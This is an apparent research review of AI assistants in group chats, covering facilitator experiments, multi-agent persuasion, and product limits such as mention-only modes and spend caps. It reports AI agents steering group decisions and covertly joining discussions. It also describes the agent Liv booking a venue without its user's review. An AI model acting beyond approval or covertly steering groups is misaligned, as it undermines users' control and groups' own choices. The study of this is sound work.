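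In another version, the instructions encouraged agents to copy their partners. Consensus did not change significantly, but the ratio fell to 0.34. A smaller model, which was less consistent from round to round, also had less influence on the ideas, and consensus rose to 0.725. All these agents had the same number of turns, so a limit on turns would not have distinguished persistent agents from compliant ones.

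Afterwards, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an agent had written it. The exception was the group with 18 agents, where people were more willing to do so but agreed less with the final description. They may have gone along with it because nearly everyone they met was using it, but that group had only six people.

The players met in pairs rather than in one shared chat, so the game is limited evidence about group chats. In a shared chat, people could see eight participants writing almost the same sentence and either take them for a majority or become suspicious. They could also unite behind another person's description. The game rewarded players for matching each other, whatever words they used, whereas the friends care whether they go to the mountains or the sea. The participant numbers imply that each condition had only one group of 24, so chance differences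 between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

### Drawing out quiet members

An assistant can also use its turns to bring in quiet members. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an AI facilitator that did this. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron, so a group could discover that Eldoron was the better choice only if members shared what they knew.

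The experiment included 281 groups. Some had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities. Their job was to hear from everyone and keep track of the arguments.

GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages (for example, "Red, we haven't heard from you"), while human facilitators did so in 25 per cent of theirs. All five members contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, 47 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 39 per cent of those without help. Groups with GPT-4o also mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help.

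The extra facts didn't lead to better choices. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23 per cent chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of those without help. With 70 groups in each condition, the margin of error for the difference is about 15 percentage points either way, so it could easily be due to chance, and a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. If the groups with GPT-4o had decided by counting the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues think that people may have judged the new facts in light of their first impressions.

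The charity facilitators changed some decisions without making participation more equal, whereas GPT-4o made participation more equal without a detectable effect on decisions.

GPT-4o also took up more of the chat than human facilitators did. In ten minutes it posted seven messages averaging 79 words, about 550 words in total, while human facilitators posted nine messages averaging nine words. Members found GPT-4o more distracting, though they rated neither as very distracting. Some appreciated its questions to individuals, but one said it had "singled me out". People feel obliged to answer such questions, which is probably why they draw out quiet members and why some members resent them.

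Facilitators may be able to say less and still work about as well. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator with automatically learned instructions took 24.7 per cent fewer turns and used 29.0 per cent fewer words than an expert version. People felt about as heard with either, and the groups did about equally well on their tasks. However, the two versions ran in separate studies, so the comparison was not randomised.

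### Three messages in ten minutes

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested an assistant that took very few turns. Groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the assistant compared the discussion with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from experts' answers. It then picked a missing argument at random and posted it with a short explanation, starting with words such as "Have you considered reliability?"

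In the first of two experiments, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot used an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, and groups without it used 14.7. In the second, with 2,611 people, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers presented it, and groups without it averaged 15.4. An increase of one or two arguments is about what one would expect if people took up half of the bot's three suggestions. The effect was more reliable when the bot appeared as a moderator, with its messages highlighted in orange, than when it appeared as an ordinary participant.

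The bot did not change how evenly people took part, whether measured by messages or by length. But in the second experiment, people thought they had less opportunity to contribute with the bot present.

The bot steered what the groups talked about, but Vuk and colleagues don't show that it changed anybody's mind about AI in healthcare. It chose its arguments at random from a list, so it did not consistently favor one side. But someone could write a list with arguments for only one side. The bot would post just as rarely, so a limit on its turns would affect it no differently.

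### Tone and the number of voices

Two assistants can post equally often and still affect a group differently. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put AI agents into groups of three without telling the 905 human participants. Some agents were told to be supportive and others to be contrarian. Both kinds followed the same random schedule and wrote messages of about the same length.

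In groups of two people and one agent, a contrarian agent lowered discussion quality by 0.86 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, according to raters who didn't know which groups included AI. It also made people feel less safe speaking up. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on how safe people felt. Since both agents took part about equally, their different effects probably came from what they wrote.

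The agents mostly didn't affect how well people did when they repeated the task alone. One exception was a puzzle about surviving in the cold, where people who had worked with one contrarian agent improved more than those in all-human groups. An assistant that makes a discussion less pleasant may still help people correct their mistakes.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several agents that share a view influence people more than a single agent does. Each participant discussed two social issues with one, three or five agents, with about 30 people in each condition. The agents presented the same arguments in the same order, whether one agent gave them all or several took turns.

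When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents shifted the participant's opinion towards their own by 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while a single agent shifted it 0.16 points the other way. Five agents did not produce a larger shift than three, and more participants in that condition moved away from the agents' view. The number of agents made a significant difference on only one of the two issues when each was analysed separately.

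Each chat in Song and colleagues' experiment contained only one person, so the experiment shows how several agents can affect someone who has no human ally. In a classic conformity experiment that Vuk and colleagues cite, people were much less likely to go along with a clearly wrong majority if even one other person dissented. If three assistants all recommended the coast, Marta might therefore find it easier to hold out for the huts with Joel on her side.

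### Whether people discount an AI's contributions

The evidence is mixed on whether people resist steering just because they know a message comes from an AI. Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between a bot with an AI label and the same bot without one. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that the label mattered a good deal when people were competing for money.

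In one experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. They could not chat and made proposals by moving on a grid. Two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen told opponents that some were AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less per round. Most of the gap came from smaller payments in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out of deals more often. Describing the AI as acting on behalf of a person made no clear difference.

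These results may differ because any point an AI player gained was one that somebody else lost, whereas people lost nothing by adopting the bot's argument. If so, people's reluctance would protect them more from an assistant bargaining for its owner than from one that seemed only to be helping.

People also have to know which participants are AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports that 786 participants, in groups like those of Yan and colleagues, recognised 32 per cent of their AI teammates as AI but also mistook 28 per cent of the humans for AI, which is no better than chance. The participants often relied on clues such as speed and fluency, which were poor guides to who was human, although software could distinguish the AI from the humans by their messages with high accuracy.

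### Talking time and influence among people

People who talk a lot usually also have more influence. *ML-SPEAK* (2024), a study of turn-taking patterns, calls frequent speaking one of the most consistent predictors of who emerges as a leader. It also cites research showing that more dominant people tend to speak for longer in total. Some researchers, including MacLaren and colleagues in a 2020 paper, call the link with leadership the babble hypothesis. Their paper, cited in *Visualizing Collective Idea Generation and Innovation Processes in Social Networks* (2021), reports that speaking time predicts leadership in small groups.

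The pattern also appears in writing. *Follow the Leader* (2022) examined how software developers become leaders of open-source projects, where much of the discussion is typed. The amount of text a developer posted had the strongest association with becoming a leader. The association with words expressing certainty was much weaker, as a one-standard-deviation increase in their use went with a 0.8 per cent higher rate of becoming a leader.

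Part of this link may exist because people give more turns to those they already respect, and because someone who knows or cares more about a subject may talk more and persuade more. Someone can also lead a group without changing a particular decision. *Linguistic Markers of Influence in Informal Interactions* (2017) describes research in which people saw group members as more influential if they spoke more often or interrupted successfully. Members ranked higher still if their turns and interruptions expressed views typical of their group.

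Timing can matter even when everyone speaks equally often. In the computer simulations in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), members who spoke early had more influence on the current discussion, while those who waited had more influence over a series of discussions. Waiting let them use what the others had said to improve their estimates, which made them look like better judges. A quick assistant can either answer before anyone else or wait and post a well-informed summary.

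In the AI experiments, the link between talk and influence looks weaker. Of the two charity facilitators, the one that wrote less had the larger effect on donations, and three short messages were enough to change which arguments people used. GPT-4o's 550 words had no detectable effect on which city the groups chose. The tasks and the assistants' instructions differed too much for a precise comparison. A plausible reason for the weaker link is that people who talk at length spend time and effort, which suggests that the subject matters to them, while a long message from a model doesn't show commitment in the same way.

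### Whether equal turns would prevent steering

Limiting an assistant to an equal share of turns would not prevent it from steering the group. Chen and colleagues' agents had exactly an equal share, and the charity facilitators in the second experiment had slightly less.

Limiting the assistant to an equal share of the words would be stricter. With the facilitator that followed principles, each person wrote about 44 words and the facilitator wrote 120, so an equal limit would have removed nearly two-thirds of its text. But it could still have written, "Joel suggests 10 per cent for the women's fund. Does everyone agree?", which is only 12 words. If restating a proposal is what changed how the group divided the money, the facilitator could have done it three times within a 44-word limit.

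A limit on turns would still remove some opportunities to steer. An assistant that has used its only message can't bring up the coast again after the friends have gone back to discussing the huts. A combined limit for several assistants would also make it harder for them to look like a majority.

A tight limit on messages may also make each remaining message more influential. If a system like Inner Thoughts, which posts only its highest-scoring draft, were limited to one message an evening in a chat about a group trip, it might drop the bus times and the packing list. It might keep the message about cheap cottages, which could affect where the group decides to stay.

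## Assistants in everyday chats, and the limits set by products and platforms

The assistant in the friends' chat closely resembles the one in ChatGPT group chats, a product that OpenAI launched in November 2025 and has since begun to close. It started as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later OpenAI began extending it to users of its free and personal plans worldwide. A chat could hold up to twenty people, and ChatGPT posted both unasked and when mentioned. OpenAI suggested using it to compare destinations for a weekend trip or to settle a friendly debate as an "impartial referee", and a group that uses it in these ways is asking it to steer the conversation.

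Each ChatGPT reply counted against the usage limit of the person it was answering, while people's messages to each other didn't count. If ChatGPT had answered Marta's open question about the huts, the reply would have counted against her limit, although she hadn't asked ChatGPT. This capped ChatGPT's total replies only loosely, because a group of twenty had twenty separate limits. It may also have favoured some members. The choice of model depended on the plan of the person ChatGPT was answering, so if Sam paid for a subscription and Joel didn't, Sam could get better answers, and perhaps keep getting them after Joel had reached his limit.

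Members could restrain the assistant too. ChatGPT didn't interrupt when a tester for the website Make Tech Easier exchanged greetings with friends, but at other moments it joined in unasked. The tester then found a setting that restricted it to replying when mentioned. Members could also write instructions for each group or mute notifications, though muting left the messages in the chat.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody can create or join a group chat after 9 July 2026, and existing chats become read-only. OpenAI says it is retiring the feature to simplify ChatGPT, so the closure is poor evidence about whether people liked the assistant's timing.

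OpenAI still wants people to use ChatGPT together, but its newer product is built around documents. *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a workspace where people and AI edit the same pages. Turn-taking hardly applies there. If the friends kept their itinerary in such a document, an assistant could replace the huts with a cottage without posting a message, so its share of the messages would be zero.

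### Assistants that wait for a mention

In 2023, Wavelength, a private group messaging app that closed in 2024, added chatbots that replied only when someone mentioned them. Gruber (2025), a technology writer who advised the Wavelength team, calls knowing when to respond "a really hard problem to solve". A mention-only bot avoids this problem because people decide when it responds.

OpenAI's assistant for workplace chat works the same way. People call it by writing @ChatGPT in Slack or Microsoft Teams, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, and an administrator can choose which Slack channels may use it. In Slack, its replies stay in a thread, and people mention it again to continue, according to the app's Slack listing.

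An assistant that replies only when summoned can't jump in to answer an open question before Joel does. How much it talks depends on how often people summon it and how long its replies are. If one in five of the friends' messages summons it, and its replies average 67 words while their messages average ten, it writes 57 per cent of the words in the chat.

The assistant can also steer the group. Koala's users, for example, narrowed down its list instead of making their own. The person who summons the assistant also chooses the question. Priya could write "@assistant, how much would we save by going to the coast?" and get a paragraph supporting her plan two seconds later, while Joel has to type his reply himself.

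One mention can also lead to several turns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) says that since May 2026, workspace agents, which companies build for particular jobs, have been able to answer relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread after a single mention. Whoever sets up the agent can restrict it to mentions or have it respond to "all relevant messages" in a channel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*. Other people in the channel may want a different setting from the one that person chose. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes an agent, built by the company's own product team, that answers employees' questions in Slack without being asked to.

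### Claude in Slack channels

Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack, in June 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) described unprompted updates as "ambient" behaviour that customers could enable. The product is still in public beta, and its documentation, *When Claude responds*, lists automatic replies as the default.

Claude reads each message in the channel and usually does nothing. It may offer to take a concrete next step, or post a short reply if it already has the answer from the channel's history or its own memory. It may also start longer work in a thread, but if the message doesn't mention Claude, someone in the channel must have asked it to pick up that kind of work. If a message adds a detail to something it is already working on, it can use the detail without posting.

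Claude also records whether people act on its unprompted replies or ignore them, and it replies less in a channel that ignores them. This is a rough substitute for a person's embarrassment. The friends could quieten such an assistant by ignoring it, without complaining to it or to each other. But the mechanism doesn't limit successful steering, because people act on those replies. If Priya takes up the remark about cottages and the friends book one, the assistant has no reason to post less.

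By default, Claude stops reading a channel's general messages once enough of them have gone by since its last post, or after more than ten days in which it hasn't posted and nobody has mentioned it. It starts reading them again when someone mentions it. In Inner Thoughts, by contrast, the assistant speaks more readily the longer it has been quiet.

Claude replies to another bot only when the bot's message mentions it. Two assistants with this rule can keep each other talking only if each keeps mentioning the other, which makes endless loops much less likely. Everyone in a channel also shares one Claude, so three colleagues can't each add their own, although they could still add assistants from other companies.

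Some of Claude's offers appear on a card that only one person can see. If Marta accepts one, everyone in the thread gets a message saying that she did and quoting the suggestion, so they can see where the idea came from. If she declines, the others see nothing, and she could then propose the same thing in her own words, as participants in the trial of Jarvis did when they read its answer off the screen and stated the fact themselves.

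Members can tell Claude to stay out of a thread unless mentioned, or set the whole channel to mentions only, unless an administrator has locked that setting. Giving one of its replies a thumbs-down mutes the thread. This is easier than sending an agent away in front of a partner, which most pairs in the study by Johnson and colleagues avoided. Any member can also remove Claude from the channel with a typed command, unless the company's Slack administrator has restricted the command. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access*, another member can add Claude back, but an administrator can switch it off for the channel so that inviting it again has no effect.

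### Limits on reading, speed and spending

Limits like these work in different ways, and different people control them.

| Limit | Who usually controls it | Speed | Share | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention-only mode | Members, administrators or the assistant's builder | Stops it racing people to open turns | Depends on how often people summon it | Blocks uninvited suggestions |
| Restricted reading | Administrators or the platform | Stops it answering what it can't see | Leaves it fewer messages to answer | May make its summaries less complete |
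| Posting-rate cap | The maker or the platform | Stops bursts of messages | High ceiling on messages, none on words | Little effect |
| Slow mode | The group's moderators | Forces a wait between posts | Ceiling on messages, none on words | Little effect |
| Spending cap | Whoever pays | No effect until reached | Stops paid work once reached | No effect on free replies |
| Muting a thread | Members | Stops replies there | Stops replies there | Leaves earlier suggestions |
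| Removal | Members or administrators | Stops all posts | Stops all posts | Leaves earlier suggestions |

An assistant that receives only the messages that mention it never sees Marta's open question, so it can't answer. This limit is firmer than an instruction to stay quiet, because the model can't misjudge when to speak. Administrators can also block Claude from Slack channels by name, which stops it from reading or replying there. According to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can run tasks that start whenever a message appears in a Slack channel, but only in channels the app has joined, and users can narrow a task to one sender or thread.

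Limiting which messages the assistant reads protects the friends' open turns, but it could also make the assistant's account of their discussion more one-sided. If the assistant has seen Priya's request for a summary but not Joel's worry about the drive, the summary will leave out the worry.

A posting-rate cap, which limits how many messages a bot may send in a given time, can stop a flood of messages but still let the bot post more often than people, who type slowly. At the pace of the chats that Wang and colleagues collected, a bot capped at one message a second could post at least 14 times for each human message. Anthropic limits how quickly Claude can start threads and deliver messages, and its *Set a spend limit* puts the usual wait at a few seconds. Even with that delay, Claude could post much faster than a person typing on a phone.

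Slow mode, which some chat platforms offer, makes each participant wait between messages. If the wait is 30 seconds and applies to the assistant as well as the friends, the assistant can still post 120 times an hour, at any length the platform allows. The delay affects people who split a thought into several short messages. Ilona, who sent her Finnish theatre group three messages within 14 seconds, would have needed at least a minute. Slow mode thus encourages people to write long messages, where the assistant's speed advantage is greatest.

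Spending caps limit only some of what an assistant says in a group chat. Companies pay for Claude's work in their channels and can cap the monthly total, but reading, deciding whether to reply, and giving short replies from what it already knows are free and don't count towards the cap. If one of the friends had posted the price of cottages a month ago, Claude could repeat it at no charge, and a remark of that kind changed their trip. In ChatGPT's group chats, by contrast, every reply used up part of somebody's allowance.

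### Counting who talks too much

None of these limits depends on how much the assistant talks compared with anyone else. In *Diplomat*, Hogan, Baer and Purtilo (2021) tested rules that did, but applied them to people. Five groups of four or five students discussed a question on Slack for up to 20 minutes. In four of the groups, a researcher posed as an automated agent and followed fixed rules. The rules included addressing anyone who had posted more than half of a run of eight or more messages, and anyone who had not posted for eight messages.

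The agent commented on overtalking only twice. One student then posted just two messages in the remaining third of the discussion, and the other slowed down for a while, then sped up again. All three students it addressed for being quiet posted at least once afterwards, but this came too near the end for any lasting effect to show. About half of the students who met an agent said they would include it again, and about a quarter disliked it. Because the trial had one group for each set of rules, it shows only that people sometimes respond to such reminders. Hogan and colleagues later built the Diplomat software so that others could run larger trials without a researcher operating the agent.

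The threshold for talking too much was high. The agent intervened only when someone had posted at least five of eight messages, although an equal share in a group of five is 1.6. An assistant that answered every human message once would post four of any eight and stay within the limit, even if it wrote 87 per cent of the words. As written, the rule about quiet members also seems not to cover people who have never posted, who made up a fifth of the members in the discussions Shao examined.

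Developers could easily apply such a rule to the assistant, as the designers of the Mafia agent did. It is hard to know how today's products would fare, because OpenAI's announcement of group chats and Anthropic's account of when Claude responds give no figures for the assistant's share of messages or words. Anthropic's remark that Claude usually does nothing sets only a loose limit on these shares. If it means that Claude answers fewer than half of people's messages, Claude sends less than a third of all messages. If its replies were 6.7 times as long as people's messages, its share of words could still approach 77 per cent.

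Anthropic's customers can see their spending broken down by type of work, including "proactive" work that Claude started before anyone addressed it. The breakdown helps them control costs, but it doesn't measure how much Claude talks, because it omits free replies and an hour of paid work may produce only one message. To find Claude's share of the messages in a channel, a company would have to count them itself.

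### Messages sent in a person's name

Counting messages also requires knowing who wrote each one. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, draft and send texts through the Messages app on a Mac. By default the user must approve each text before ChatGPT sends it, and OpenAI warns against granting permanent approval, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac*.

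Suppose Marta uses the plugin in the friends' chat. Because it operates her own Messages app, its texts presumably reach the others like any text from her. When Joel asks her whether she would rather drive or take the train, rule 1a gives her the turn, and ChatGPT may write her reply. If the message is long or dull, the others will blame her. Marta has a reputation among her friends to protect, so in one respect this restores the restraint that an assistant lacks, but only if she reads what goes out.

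The approval step gives Marta a chance to read each message and slows the assistant to the speed of a person reading. People read much faster than they type on a phone, so she could still send long messages at more than six times her usual rate while reading everything she approves. Permanent approval removes this delay.

Anyone using the log to measure each person's share of the chat would credit all of these messages to Marta. If Priya used the plugin too, the chat might be mostly two assistants answering each other, with no participant labelled as AI.

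Approval can also protect a group from a task that runs in the background. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI began letting some subscribers create tasks that respond to new messages in a Slack channel, for example by drafting next steps after a client gives feedback. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the user must first add @ChatGPT to the channel, and actions that require approval wait until the user has reviewed them.

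### An agent in existing friend groups

Gruber liked that ChatGPT's group chats took place inside ChatGPT, because people could be certain which of their chats an AI was reading. Other products work in chats that friends already have. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* describes a bot from Continua that people add to a text group by its phone number or to a Discord chat by its user name. The article also mentions the worry that such bots will interrupt or help too much.

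*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* gives a rare account of what happens next. Leonardo Borges, who led the study, built an agent called Liv on a Claude model and put it into nine of his own WhatsApp and Signal groups, which had about 15 to 20 people in all. He drew on two months of use and written interviews with 12 of those people. He was also the main subject and the only person who coded the data, and he sells a version of the agent, so his account is better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does.

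In its first group, Liv appeared as a prefix on Borges's own messages. Three days later he gave it a phone number, and it began to post under its own name. The others could then see which messages came from Liv, but they couldn't tell whether Borges had just asked for a message, had left a standing instruction, or had nothing to do with it. Claude Tag partly deals with this problem in Slack by adding a short description of the task to its name when a reply comes from a particular task.

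The uncertainty matters more when an agent can act. In one group, Borges told the agent Liv to sort out a venue with "the crew" and let him know when it was done. Liv booked one without his reviewing it. His friends could not tell whether the venue was his preference or Liv's, so they did not know which of them to object to. In another case, someone impersonated Borges to get Liv to act for him, and Liv detected the attempt from the message's metadata.

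The groups dealt with Liv in different ways. In one, Borges asked each member for permission. Another existed to break the agent. In a third, somebody brought in Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, and a member told it "you're excused, please leave", while Liv stayed. People use the same kind of sanction on each other, though the study reports only one such incident.

People also complained when Liv said too little. One friend was hurt that it hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby and asked it why. Another was frustrated when it forgot Borges's birthday. People complain in the same way when someone doesn't return a greeting, and an agent that tried to avoid such complaints would have to post more. Once friends treat an assistant as one of the group, conversational norms can therefore increase its share of the talk as well as reduce it.

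The 12 people interviewed had all stayed in their groups after Liv arrived, so the interviews leave out anyone who left because of it. Those who stayed could tell Liv to be quiet, but only Borges controlled its memory and the switch that suspended it.
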